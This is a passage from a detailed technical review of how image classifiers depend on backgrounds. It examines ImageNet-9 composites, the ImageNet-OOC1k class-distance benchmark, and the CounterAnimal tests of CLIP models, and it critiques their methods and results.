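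The loss of 13.9 points may not come from pasting alone, because Mixed-Same also changes the scene. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested pasting more directly by putting each object back onto its own background. The objects came from COCO, a photograph collection with detailed object outlines. A classifier passed if its number of correct answers, out of 800, changed by at most 8. On one set of photographs 18 of 20 classifiers passed, and on another 14 of 20 did. Careful pasting therefore does little net harm to most classifiers. Much of the loss on ImageNet-9 may come from GrabCut's rougher outlines, or from replacing one bird's surroundings with another's. ImageNet-9 can't separate these two causes because it has no version with objects pasted back onto their own backgrounds.

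### Why ImageNet-trained networks have smaller gaps

The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 has a smaller gap than the nine-class one mainly because it scores 7.6 points lower on same-class backgrounds. On random backgrounds, the two score almost the same, 76.3% and 75.6% respectively. The smaller gap therefore reflects less benefit from a helpful background and shouldn't be read as better object recognition.

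The coarse classes may be part of the reason. A network that has learned 52 kinds of bird may associate penguins with ice, so a forest from another bird photograph would help it little, even though the forest counts as a matching background in Mixed-Same. ImageNet-trained networks also have 630 possible answers outside the nine classes. If the scoring counts those as errors, that will also lower the networks' scores on composites and background-only images.

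Xiao and colleagues considered a related explanation, that telling similar classes apart forces a network to rely on the object. They took 16 ImageNet classes from each of the nine groups and trained networks on the same images, using between 9 and 144 labels. The gap was 15.6 points with the coarsest labels and 13.3 with the finest, and accuracy on the original photographs also fell. Finer labels therefore seem to explain only a small part of the difference.

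They also varied the amount of training data, from a quarter of the standard set to four times its size, and found almost no change in the gap. But in their full results, a ResNet-50 trained on the standard set had a gap of 20.2 points, compared with 14.3 for one trained on the larger set. The two experiments used different learning rates, and the larger set includes photographs without bounding boxes, so it is hard to say which result is more informative. Even the 14.3-point gap is well above the ImageNet-trained network's 6.0. Training on photographs of other classes might explain the remaining difference, but Xiao and colleagues leave the question open.

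### What backgrounds reveal by themselves

To see how much information backgrounds contain, Xiao and colleagues trained networks on the three versions without objects. These networks scored between 42% and 49% on the original photographs, about four times chance. Backgrounds also carry some information about much finer classes. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested 35 models on background-only images from 1,000 classes, and all of them scored above the 0.1% expected by chance.

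Some of this information comes from the size and shape of the hole where the object was. That would explain why the control network, trained only on cut-out objects, scored 22.6% on the tiled images and 23.6% on those with black rectangles. Tiling barely hides the hole, since the two scores are so close. A network trained on images with random backgrounds scored only about 15%, perhaps because object size is harder to learn from those images.

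This control network also had a background gap of 11.8 points (47.6% on same-class backgrounds and 35.9% on random ones), even though its training images had black backgrounds. It should have had no chance to learn that birds go with trees. There are at least two possible explanations:

- **Leftover background around the objects.** Nobody checked the training cut-outs by hand, so some probably kept a rim of grass or water. The network could have learned from that.
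- **Leftover traces of objects in the backgrounds.** A tiled patch shows the size of the object that used to be there, and a leg or tail may stick out of the box. In Mixed-Same these traces come from an object of the correct class, whereas in Mixed-Rand they usually don't. Subtracting one accuracy from the other therefore doesn't remove their effect.

The control network's 11.8-point gap means that a gap of a few points is not clear evidence that a network relies on scenery. Subtracting 11.8 points from every other network's gap would still be wrong. The control network was poor at recognising objects on any photographic background, so weak hints may have affected it more than they would an ordinary network.

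### Do a third of the images need their background?

According to Xiao and colleagues, a network trained on the standard ImageNet-9 photographs needs the background to classify about 35% of the test images correctly. They compared its predictions on the full photograph, the object on a random background, and the tiled background alone. The 35% are the images it classifies correctly in the original but not on a random background. It can classify some of these from the background alone and needs both the background and the object for others.

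The opposite happened in only about 3% of the images, where the network recognised the object on a random background but got the full photograph wrong, giving the same wrong answer as for the background alone. Backgrounds in ordinary photographs therefore helped this network far more often than they misled it.

The 35% figure probably overstates how many images need their background. The network scored 86.0% on the originals, 73.8% on same-class backgrounds and 53.6% on random ones, so it lost about 12 of the 32 points even when the new background came from the same class. A random background can also mislead a network that would have recognised the object with no background at all. The network scored 63.2% on plain black backgrounds, almost 10 points more than on random ones.

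The matched composites can also show how a network responds to a single image. Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, tested 72 models on pairs of images with the same object and different backgrounds. Both images emerge gradually from a shared blur, while the program records the difference in the probability of the correct class. DECAF divides this response into three parts:

- *Evidence* is a difference in the same direction as the final one.
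- *Contradiction* is a difference in the opposite direction.
- *Fragility* is a difference that appears along the way when the finished images produce almost none.

You then compared cases with nearly equal total responses but different behaviour in separate tests. The largest of the three parts matched a behaviour seen in those tests 96.4% of the time, compared with 35.0% using only the size of the response. A strong response to a background swap may therefore mean that the network depends on the original background, that the new background has shifted its prediction towards another class, or that it is unstable on partly revealed images.

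### The worst background for each object

Xiao and colleagues also searched for backgrounds that would cause errors. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. The nine-class ResNet-50 is still right on 75.6% of the images in Mixed-Rand, where the backgrounds were not chosen to cause errors, so 87.5% is not the error rate for changed backgrounds in general.

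The difference arises because the search gives each object many chances to fail. If it covered every test background from the other eight classes, it tried each object on 3,600 backgrounds. If each background had the same independent chance of causing a misclassification, a chance of about 0.06%, or one in 1,700, would be enough to produce at least one failure for 87.5% of the objects.

Real backgrounds vary much more than that. The most effective insect background made a nine-class ResNet-50 classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. At least one insect background worked for 67% of them, so a single picture was enough for most of the objects that could be misclassified this way. The 87.5% figure is relevant if an attacker can choose any background for each object. The background gap better indicates what happens when backgrounds change at random.

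Li measured a case between these two extremes, in which each type of object always had the same type of background. The test used eight object types, such as cars and dogs, and eight background types, such as snow and sea. Li used half of 40 ImageNet classifiers to find the one-to-one pairing with the lowest accuracy, then tested the other half on that pairing with new photographs. Among the 14 classifiers that passed the pasting check, mean accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% over random pairings of the same objects and backgrounds. The pairing was therefore hard for classifiers in general, not just for those Li used to choose it.

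Two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, caused most of this 6.6-point drop. In the classifiers used to choose the pairing, buildings lowered accuracy on airplanes by 51 points compared with a plain grey background, while clouds lowered it by 4. No background changed their accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points. An average such as the background gap can hide differences this large between objects.

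### Training on random backgrounds

If backgrounds carry no information about the label during training, a network has no reason to learn from them. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-50s on different versions of ImageNet-9:

| Tested on | Trained on Original | Trained on Mixed-Same | Trained on Mixed-Rand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 75.0% | 73.2% |
| Only-FG | 63.2% | 61.7% | 74.9% |
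| Mixed-Same | 73.8% | 74.4% | 71.3% |
| Mixed-Rand | 53.6% | 51.4% | 71.5% |
| Mixed-Next | 48.8% | 45.4% | 71.1% |
| Only-BG-T | 40.5% | 41.6% | 14.6% |
| **Background gap** | 20.2 | 23.0 | −0.2 |

Training on random backgrounds eliminated the gap. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy by 18 points on random backgrounds and by 22 points on Mixed-Next, where every background comes from a wrong class. The other methods that Xiao and colleagues tried, including training the network to resist tiny pixel changes, were much less effective.

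Training with uninformative backgrounds lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 12.7 points. Most of this drop seems to come from training only on rough composites, which look different from ordinary photographs, rather than from losing a useful cue. The network trained on Mixed-Same lost 10.9 points even though its training backgrounds were still informative.

If so, adding unaltered photographs to the training set should recover most of the loss, and later work supports this. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), which introduced DFR, started with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and retrained only its last layer. With a last layer trained on original photographs, the network scored 92% on objects against black backgrounds and 86% on objects against random ones. Training the last layer on equal numbers of originals and random composites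 improved both scores and only slightly reduced accuracy on the originals.

*Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) also paired each photograph with a random-background version, and added a penalty when the network's loss differed between the two. This improved accuracy on both the original photographs and the composites. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) used background swaps in self-supervised training, where a network learns from unlabelled images, partly by matching different views of the same picture. Swapping the background in some of the views raised ImageNet accuracy by about 1 to 2 points.

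In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to the full ImageNet dataset. They cut out the objects with newer segmentation tools, filled the holes with a neural network, and pasted the objects at random positions and sizes. A small vision transformer trained only on these composites reached 68.7% accuracy, about 10 points below the 79.1% from ordinary training. Mixing in unaltered photographs raised accuracy to 81.2%. The largest gain for any network was 6 points, but some networks whose ordinary training already used strong data augmentation did not improve.

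In a smaller experiment, Nauen and colleagues took backgrounds from the object's own photograph, other images of its class, or images of any class. Images of any class gave the highest accuracy. Breaking the link between objects and backgrounds can therefore improve accuracy even on ordinary photographs, where the link is useful.

ForAug also reduced the difference in accuracy between original and random backgrounds on ImageNet-9. This difference, which is distinct from the background gap, could shrink just because a network has adapted to pasted objects. The transformers also improved on CounterAnimal, a set of unedited photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings. This is better evidence that they relied less on backgrounds, because the photographs contain no pasted edges.

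## ImageNet-OOC1k: how accuracy falls as the background becomes less related

The background gap on ImageNet-9 counts all random backgrounds the same, whether a hen's new background comes from a photograph of a duck or a piano. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig) replaces the two-way comparison of matching and random backgrounds with a scale. Its benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, ranks the other classes by their distance from the class originally pictured against each background, and measures how accuracy changes along that ranking.

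### Objects, backgrounds and composites

The objects come from ImageNet-S, a dataset introduced in *Large-scale Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation* (2021). Its annotators marked which pixels belong to the object in 12,419 ImageNet validation photographs. Bersch and colleagues used these outlines to cut out 12,321 objects from 918 classes.

To make the backgrounds, Bersch and colleagues removed the objects from 1,137 photographs and filled the holes with a neural network. Xiao and colleagues had avoided such filling because it might add something typical of the missing class. Bersch and colleagues selected each region by hand, repeated the filling where necessary and discarded bad results, which reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

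The main experiment uses 260 backgrounds, ten from each of 26 scene groups such as forest, snow, road and table. A program pasted up to four objects of every class onto each background, producing 953,862 composites. It chose each object's size and position at random, without regard to distance.

Each background keeps the class of the object removed from it. The scene behind a jacamar (a tropical bird) still counts as "jacamar" after the bird is removed. The scale therefore measures the distance between two object classes, and only indirectly how well an object suits a scene.

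### Computing the distance

A classifier's final layer has a list of weights for each class. To score a class, the network multiplies the image's features by that class's weights and adds up the results. Two classes whose weights point in similar directions respond to similar features, so the weights can roughly represent each class. In *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes*, Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) tested this idea on five networks by classifying images using only the angle between the image's features and each class's weights. Accuracy fell by about one point at most.

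Bersch and colleagues computed the distance in four steps:

1. For each pair of classes $i$ and $j$ in one classifier, they took the weights $u_i$ and $u_j$ and calculated the cosine dissimilarity. It is 0 if the weights point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles:

$$D_{ij}=1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

2. They standardized each classifier's values by subtracting the mean over all pairs and dividing by the standard deviation.
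3. They averaged the standardized values over ten classifiers, five of them vision transformers and five convolutional networks.
4. They rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1, then ranked the classes by distance from each background's class.

Here is a made-up example with three classes and two classifiers. Classifier A has two features, and its weights are (1, 0) for hen, (0.8, 0.6) for duck and (0, 1) for piano. The cosine between the hen and duck weights is 0.8, so their dissimilarity is 0.2.

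| Pair | Dissimilarity, A | Dissimilarity, B | Standardized, A | Standardized, B | Average | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hen and duck | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.98 | −1.39 | −1.18 | 0 |
| Duck and piano | 0.40 | 1.05 | −0.39 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Hen and piano | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.37 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1 |

Classifier A's values are much more spread out than B's, so without step 2, A would dominate the average, and the distance between duck and piano would be 0.45 instead of 0.69.

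Ranks are relative to the background, so the low end of the scale can include poor matches if the background's class has few close relatives. In this example, duck is the nearest class to a piano background, although the two are not close.

### The fall in accuracy

Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, and all of them did worse as distance increased. From the nearest 25 classes to the farthest 25, accuracy fell by 14.5 points on average, and by 9 to 19 points depending on the model.

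Accuracy falls at an uneven rate. A straight line fitted to all the composites drops by 0.93 points per 100 ranks for the median model, or about 9 points over the whole scale. Accuracy must therefore fall faster than the line does near at least one end.

Some of the fall in accuracy is unrelated to the backgrounds. A class that resembles few others is far from most backgrounds, and if its cut-outs are hard to recognise on any background, they lower accuracy at large distances. Bersch and colleagues corrected for this by giving every cut-out and every background its own baseline, and also adjusted for size and position. This reduced the average fall from 14.5 to 9.9 points, and the lower figure is probably the better estimate of the effect of distance. Visible seams don't seem to explain the remaining fall, because adding measures of the jump in brightness and colour at the object's edge barely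 changed the slope. Other mismatches, such as an unsuitable viewpoint or lighting, may still increase with distance.

The benchmark also tests each part of the picture separately. With objects on black, white or noise backgrounds, accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. Cutting out the object may cause some of this loss, but the lack of helpful context probably does too. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, argue against suppressing backgrounds for this reason. Their method classifies both a crop of the object and the whole photograph, then uses whichever answer has the higher weighted confidence.

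Six representative models, given only the backgrounds, named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average. That is close to the score of Zhu and colleagues' background-trained network. It is far above the 3.8% of their ordinary AlexNet, perhaps because the newer models are better in general and were given filled-in scenes instead of black rectangles. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the missing object's class, compared with 2.9% when Bersch and colleagues shuffled the labels. Some of the other wrong answers, such as "seashore" for a coast, correctly described what was left in the picture.

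People also find objects harder to recognise in the wrong scene. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* reports that accuracy is 27 points lower in mismatched scenes than in matching ones for VGG-16, an older network, and 13 to 14 points lower for people. Bersch and colleagues report no human results on their composites, so it is unknown whether human accuracy would also fall as the background becomes less related to the object.

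### Is the result circular?

The distance comes from ten classifiers much like the 35 being tested, and eight of the ten are among those 35. The fall in accuracy could therefore partly result from how distance is measured. If "hen" and "duck" have similar weights, features that raise the score for "duck" tend to raise the score for "hen" too, including any that come from the pond.

The class weights may contain information about typical backgrounds. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) removed the parts of each image that showed the object before a vision transformer processed the rest. Of the remaining parts, 38.7% still indicated the correct class, compared with 56.2% when the object was present. The researchers concluded that the class weights contained some information about the usual context. So hen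 and duck could be close on the scale partly because both often appear on grass.

Accuracy was still not guaranteed to fall as the background became less related, because a background from a similar class is also evidence for that class. The pond, for example, might make a classifier call the hen a duck.

Bersch and colleagues found that the fall in accuracy was not limited to models that had contributed to the scale. It averaged 15.4 points for the eight contributors and 13.3 points for 21 models from unrelated families. They also ranked the composites using one classifier's weights at a time. For seven of the eight contributors, accuracy fell by an average of 11.4 points when the ranking used the model's own weights and 11.1 points when it used another model's. ResNet-101's accuracy fell further with its own weights (24.3 points) than with those of others (10.9 points), but its weights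 also produced a fall of 20.5 points in the other 34 models.

Bersch and colleagues then built scales from quite different sources. They took DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE, self-supervised networks that learned their features from images without labels, and trained a new final layer on each using ImageNet labels. They computed distances from that layer's weights. They also tried the similarity between example images, the similarity between class names measured with CLIP's text model, and the number of steps between classes in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

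| Source of the distance | Change in accuracy from nearest to farthest |
|---|---|
| Ten classifiers (the original scale) | Falls 14.5 points |
| New final layer on DINOv1 | Falls 8.1 points |
| New final layer on DINOv2 | Falls 10.2 points |
| New final layer on MAE | Falls 12.5 points |
| The three new layers combined | Falls 12.0 points |
| Similarity of example images, using DINOv2 | Falls, then ends about 2 points above the start |
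| CLIP similarity of class names | Falls, then ends above the start |
| Steps in WordNet | Falls, then rises again |

The three self-supervised scales agree only moderately with the original (rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.56), but accuracy falls along all of them. The result therefore doesn't depend on testing models with their own weights or on the particular ten classifiers.

A broader form of the objection still holds. With the same DINOv2 features, accuracy falls as distance increases if the distance comes from a layer trained to separate ImageNet classes, but there is no overall fall if it comes from comparing images directly. Bersch and colleagues argue that to study which class a classifier picks, the relevant distance is based on how that classifier separates classes. That is reasonable, but it limits what "less related" can mean here. The results don't show that accuracy falls steadily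 as a scene becomes stranger to a person or more distant in meaning.

The two kinds of distance partly agree. Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, used the same cosine measure and found that its agreement with WordNet rises rapidly early in training. But the two distances give different curves in the table, so one can't be used in place of the other.

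### Backgrounds that help more as they become less related

Accuracy falls with distance on average, but not on every background. Bersch and colleagues analysed the 260 backgrounds one at a time and found that accuracy tended to fall with distance on 184 and rise on 76. The rise was strong on 25, with a rank correlation above 0.5. If distance had no effect, only about three rises that strong would be expected by chance.

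Most backgrounds with a strong fall in accuracy show nature, while weak falls and rises are more common in human surroundings such as rooms and roads. Bersch and colleagues hypothesize that nature scenes create stronger expectations about what belongs in them.

A simpler possible explanation is that some objects are harder to recognise than others. The results for single backgrounds use raw accuracy, without the correction for hard cut-outs. For a background from an animal photograph, the near classes are mostly animals and the far ones mostly manufactured objects. The order is roughly reversed for a background from a furniture photograph. If models recognise cut-out animals more easily than cut-out manufactured objects, accuracy would fall with distance on the animal background and rise on the furniture background, even if neither background had any influence. This can't explain the whole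 average fall, most of which remained after the correction, but it might explain much of the difference between scene types.

### Errors where many patches indicate the right object

Bersch and colleagues also examined how one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, reaches its wrong answers. The model divides a picture into 196 square patches and stores a list of numbers for each. Every layer updates these lists with information from the other patches. Another list, the class token, collects information from all the patches, and the final layer uses it to choose a class. Applying that final layer to a single patch's numbers, as Vilas and colleagues did, shows which class that patch indicates.

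ViT-B/16 correctly classified 57.2% of a sample of 75,000 composites. In about a third of its errors (14.1% of the sample), at least 20 patches indicated the correct class. Bersch and colleagues call these errors "found but lost". The correct class ranked second in at least half of them and in the top five in 98.7%. On average, 54 patches indicated the correct class in these errors, compared with 142 in the clearest correct cases and 3.5 in the other errors.

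As the background becomes less related to the object, most of the additional errors occur on images where few patches indicate the object. Found-but-lost errors explain little of the fall in accuracy.

The number of patches can also overstate the evidence, because the 54 patches are better understood as one piece of evidence that has spread than as 54 separate observations of the object. An object covers about 10% of a composite, or roughly 20 patches, so most of the 54 must show background. They indicate the object because patches exchange information. When Vilas and colleagues blocked this exchange in a similar network, the share of patches indicating the correct class dropped from 60.7% to 0.1%. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) found that the patches most similar to the class token tend to show background, and that hiding more than half of all patches,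 starting with those, didn't reduce accuracy.

To find out whether the lost answers could be recovered, Bersch and colleagues replaced the network's first choice with its second when the two scores were close, the patches indicating the second choice formed a tighter cluster, and the two classes were far apart on the scale. This corrected 4,705 errors and made 456 correct answers wrong, raising accuracy by 5.7 points. They had chosen the thresholds on the same composites, so the gain on new images would probably be smaller. With the same thresholds, four other vision transformers gained between 0.9 and 1.9 points.

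Bersch and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network sometimes fails to combine evidence it has already extracted, though they do not determine why. The problem may not be specific to mismatched backgrounds, since Vilas and colleagues found patches indicating the correct class in ordinary ImageNet photographs that their models had misclassified.

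## CounterAnimal: unusual backgrounds or harder photographs?

CounterAnimal avoids the flaws of composites by using only unedited photographs of animals. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built it for *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* by sorting photographs of each of 45 kinds of animal into an "easy" group with one background and a "hard" group with another. One version of CLIP recognised 97.6% of the polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass. However, the two groups contain different photographs of different bears, so something other than the grass may have made the bears on grass harder to recognise.

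### How CLIP's errors shaped the dataset

CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web pictures to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. To classify a new picture, the user writes a caption such as "A photo of a flamingo" for each class, and CLIP selects the caption whose numbers are most similar to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP is not trained on the task's examples. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier robustness tests were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers and might miss associations that CLIP learns from web data.

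They built the dataset in four steps:

1. They searched iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, for animals that are also ImageNet classes, and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each.
2. They removed unsuitable photographs by hand, such as those with a wrong label, a mostly hidden animal or an animal that filled too little of the frame.
3. They gave each photograph one of 14 background labels, such as snow, grass, sky or "human" (for example, a beetle on someone's hand).
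4. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest became the hard group.

The result has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. Later papers often call the groups "common" and "counter", but step 4 selects backgrounds by accuracy, not by how common they are. Wang and colleagues checked afterwards whether the easy backgrounds were also the more common ones. They searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web pictures, and counted backgrounds among the 100 closest matches for each animal. For polar bears, they counted 17 pictures with snow and one with grass. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list, as one would expect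 if CLIP had learned to associate animals with their usual scenery.

The model used for the selection, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, scored 67.1% on the easy group and 37.0% on the hard group, averaged over the animals. Every other CLIP model in the main comparison also did worse on the hard group, by 7 to 24 points, with smaller drops for larger models. Wang and colleagues infer that CLIP models in general rely on these backgrounds. ImageNet-trained models of the same design had smaller drops, so they also conclude that CLIP is not always more robust than ordinary classifiers, contrary to what earlier tests had suggested.

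They support this with a theoretical argument. In a simplified model with one object feature and one background feature, CLIP's training method learns to match captions to backgrounds if the background signal is strong and nearly always agrees with the caption. They also fine-tuned CLIP on images of nine classes, each with its own background colour in 80% of its pictures. CLIP's training method gave no clear advantage over ordinary supervised training, even when the captions named the colour. These results show that CLIP can learn background shortcuts, but not how much of the drop on CounterAnimal comes from them.

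### Does the choice of model decide the comparison?

Selecting photographs on which one CLIP model fails will tend to make CLIP models look bad. Wang and colleagues tested this by building a second version, CounterAnimal-I, in which an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose the easy and hard backgrounds. The table shows the drop from easy to hard, in points:

| Design | Training data | CounterAnimal (CLIP chose) | CounterAnimal-I (ImageNet model chose) |
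|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M (chose CounterAnimal) | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's captioned pictures | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's captioned pictures | 16.5 | 16.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B, a filtered web collection | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI's captioned pictures | 23.3 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet (chose CounterAnimal-I) | 15.4 | 27.7 |

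On CounterAnimal-I, the ImageNet models have larger drops than the CLIP models. Among models of the same design, the only exception is a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M. The clearest comparison is between the CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B and the ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, because both score 85.0% on CounterAnimal's easy group. The CLIP model's drop is 4.4 points larger than the ImageNet model's on CounterAnimal and 3.8 points smaller on CounterAnimal-I. Averaged over the two versions, their drops are almost identical, at 14.5 points for the CLIP model and 14.2 for the ImageNet model.

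Wang and colleagues interpret the reversal as evidence that the two kinds of model learn different spurious features because they are trained on different data. That is plausible, but it means CounterAnimal can't show which kind relies more on backgrounds overall. It does show that CLIP models' difficulty with the hard photographs isn't just a product of selecting on CLIP's errors, because they also drop by 10 points or more on most of the CounterAnimal-I comparisons, where the backgrounds were chosen using an ImageNet model.

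Selection also exaggerates the drop for the model used to do it. A hard group contains about 130 photographs on average, so its accuracy has a sampling error of around 4 points, and a 5-point difference between two backgrounds could easily be chance. Taking the highest and lowest of several noisy scores makes such differences more likely. The smallest drop left after selection was 10 points for the model used, so chance can't explain most of the drops, but some are clearly peculiar to that model. It did 17 points worse on beavers in grass than on beavers in water, while a ViT-B/16 trained on the same data did 9 points better. On polar bears, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scored 100% on snow and 93.6% on grass, a drop of 6 points compared with 27 for the model used for selection.

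The size of the drop also depends on the wording of the captions. When Wang and colleagues averaged over 80 caption templates instead of using "A photo of", the selecting model's drop shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points. They conclude that the selection had mainly overfitted to the original wording.

A small drop can also result from low accuracy. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, two early chat models that accept images, dropped by only 8 and 10 points when choosing among 20 labels. But they scored 48% and 40% on the easy group, so they lost 17% and 25% of their easy-group accuracy. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 dropped by 14 points in the same test, which was also about 17% of its easy-group accuracy.

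### What changes along with the background

Testing other models on the same photographs can't show whether the hard group simply contains harder pictures, because harder pictures would lower every model's accuracy. There are good reasons to suspect that it does. The easy flamingos have water behind them and the hard ones have sky, so many of the hard ones are probably flying. The easy vultures are against the sky and the hard ones are in trees, where branches may cover part of the bird.

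In some classes, the animal's colour also changes between the groups. Arctic foxes are typically white in winter and brown in summer, and the easy group shows them on snow, while the hard group shows them on grass. The selecting model's accuracy fell from 67.5% on the easy group to 26.1% on the hard group. Photographs of white foxes on grass would help show how much of this drop was due to the missing snow, but few exist. Ptarmigan, which also change colour with the seasons, have the same pair of backgrounds.

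The LAION counts can't separate these explanations either. If web pictures of arctic foxes mostly show snow, they also mostly show white foxes. CLIP's training data would then contain more animals that look like the easy group's, as well as more backgrounds like theirs.

### Removing the background

If backgrounds cause the drop, removing them should eliminate it. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with OCCAM. A segmentation model divides the picture into regions, each covering one object or part of the background. OCCAM then isolates each region, chooses the one most likely to show the main object, and classifies it with CLIP.

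They isolated regions in two ways. The first paints everything outside the region grey, then crops the picture to the region and enlarges it. The second leaves the rest of the picture visible and uses AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP with an extra input that marks the region to focus on.

They also tried two ways of choosing the region. The first picks the one for which CLIP gives the *true label* the highest probability. Nobody could use this in practice, and Rubinstein and colleagues present it only as a way to test how good the isolated objects are. The second needs no label and goes by how uncertain five CLIP models are about each region. These are the results for ViT-L/14 models:

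| Model | Picture | Region chosen using | CounterAnimal drop | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Whole | – | 15.0 | 83.6% |
| CLIP | Grey background | True label | 8.5 | 96.0% |
| CLIP | Grey background | Uncertainty | 8.8 | 86.8% |
| AlphaCLIP | Whole | – | 17.0 | 79.8% |
| AlphaCLIP | Region marked | True label | 15.2 | 89.1% |
| AlphaCLIP | Region marked | Uncertainty | 16.4 | 84.7% |

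More than half of the drop on CounterAnimal remained when the background was replaced with grey. The same change removed about three quarters of the worst-group errors on Waterbirds, whose designers deliberately added misleading backgrounds. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that backgrounds contribute to the drop on CounterAnimal but may not be its main cause, and that the animals in the hard group may themselves be about 8 to 10 points harder to recognise.

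The contrast with Waterbirds is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on using the true label to choose a region. Waterbirds has only two classes, so if CLIP guessed at random on each of five regions in a picture, at least one guess would be right 97% of the time, and choosing by the true label would find it. Without the label, accuracy in the worst group rises only to 86.8%. This is less of a problem for the CounterAnimal result, because the drop is almost the same with either way of choosing and a lucky guess among 1,000 classes is rare.

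The AlphaCLIP result is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP still receives the background. The drop barely changes, from 17.0 to 15.2 points, which would be striking if the background had been removed. Rubinstein and colleagues themselves note that backgrounds continue to affect AlphaCLIP on Waterbirds.

Even the grey-background figure is only a rough estimate of the background's share. Cropping and enlarging also remove differences in how large the animals appear, so some of the 6.5-point reduction may not come from removing the background. On the other hand, outlines may be worse for hard photographs, such as those where branches cover the animal, and that would add to the remaining 8.5 points. The quality of the outlines clearly matters, since the drop was still 12.7 points with a different segmentation method that produced poorer ones.

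### Tracing each error to a region

The second challenge comes from Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026), whose *Concept Regions Matter* examines individual errors instead of comparing accuracies. They argue that a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model used the background, and that a correct answer doesn't prove that it used the animal. For example, they found that CLIP correctly labelled one photograph of a water ouzel (a small bird that lives by streams) from the water.

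Their method has four steps:

1. The program sorts the picture's patches into seven clusters for which CLIP's image network stores similar numbers. The clusters might correspond to fur, grass or sky.
2. It blocks the network from using one cluster at a time and measures how far the similarity between the picture and the predicted caption falls. If $s$ is the original similarity and $s_k$ the similarity without cluster $k$, the cluster's importance is

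$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

3. A separate segmentation model outlines the foreground. If the important clusters overlap more with the background than with the foreground, the program counts the error as background-driven.
4. For the other errors, GPT-4o judges from the two class names whether the true and predicted classes look alike.

On CounterAnimal, a CLIP ViT-B/16 model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% of those in the hard group were driven by the background. About 60% of all errors confused classes that look alike, such as jaguars and cheetahs.

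These percentages are shares of the errors. The model makes background-driven errors on about 2.0% of all photographs in the easy group and 3.4% in the hard group. These errors therefore account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rates, a much smaller share than the 6.5 of 15.0 points that disappeared in the masking test. The two tests used different CLIP models, but that is unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy.

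### Can a background cause an error between similar species?

A better explanation is that the attribution method assigns each error to a single region, but a background can change the answer even when it isn't the most important region. Suppose CLIP is given a photograph of a water ouzel, and the bird's appearance contributes 1.8 to the score for "water ouzel" and 2.0 to the score for a similar bird. A stream in the background adds 0.5 to "water ouzel", so CLIP answers correctly, by 2.3 to 2.0. On bare ground, CLIP chooses the similar bird, by 2.0 to 1.8. The change of background caused this error, but the method would classify it as a foreground-driven confusion between similar classes because all the evidence for the wrong answer comes from the bird.

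Two of Wang and colleagues' results fit this account. Allowing OpenAI's ViT-B/16 CLIP model five guesses instead of one shrinks the drop from 16.5 to 6.5 points, so when its first guess in the hard group is wrong, the right animal is often among the next four. Restricting the possible answers to the 20 most easily confused classes leaves the drop almost unchanged, which suggests that most of the errors are between those classes. However, both results would also be likely if the hard photographs just showed the animals less clearly.

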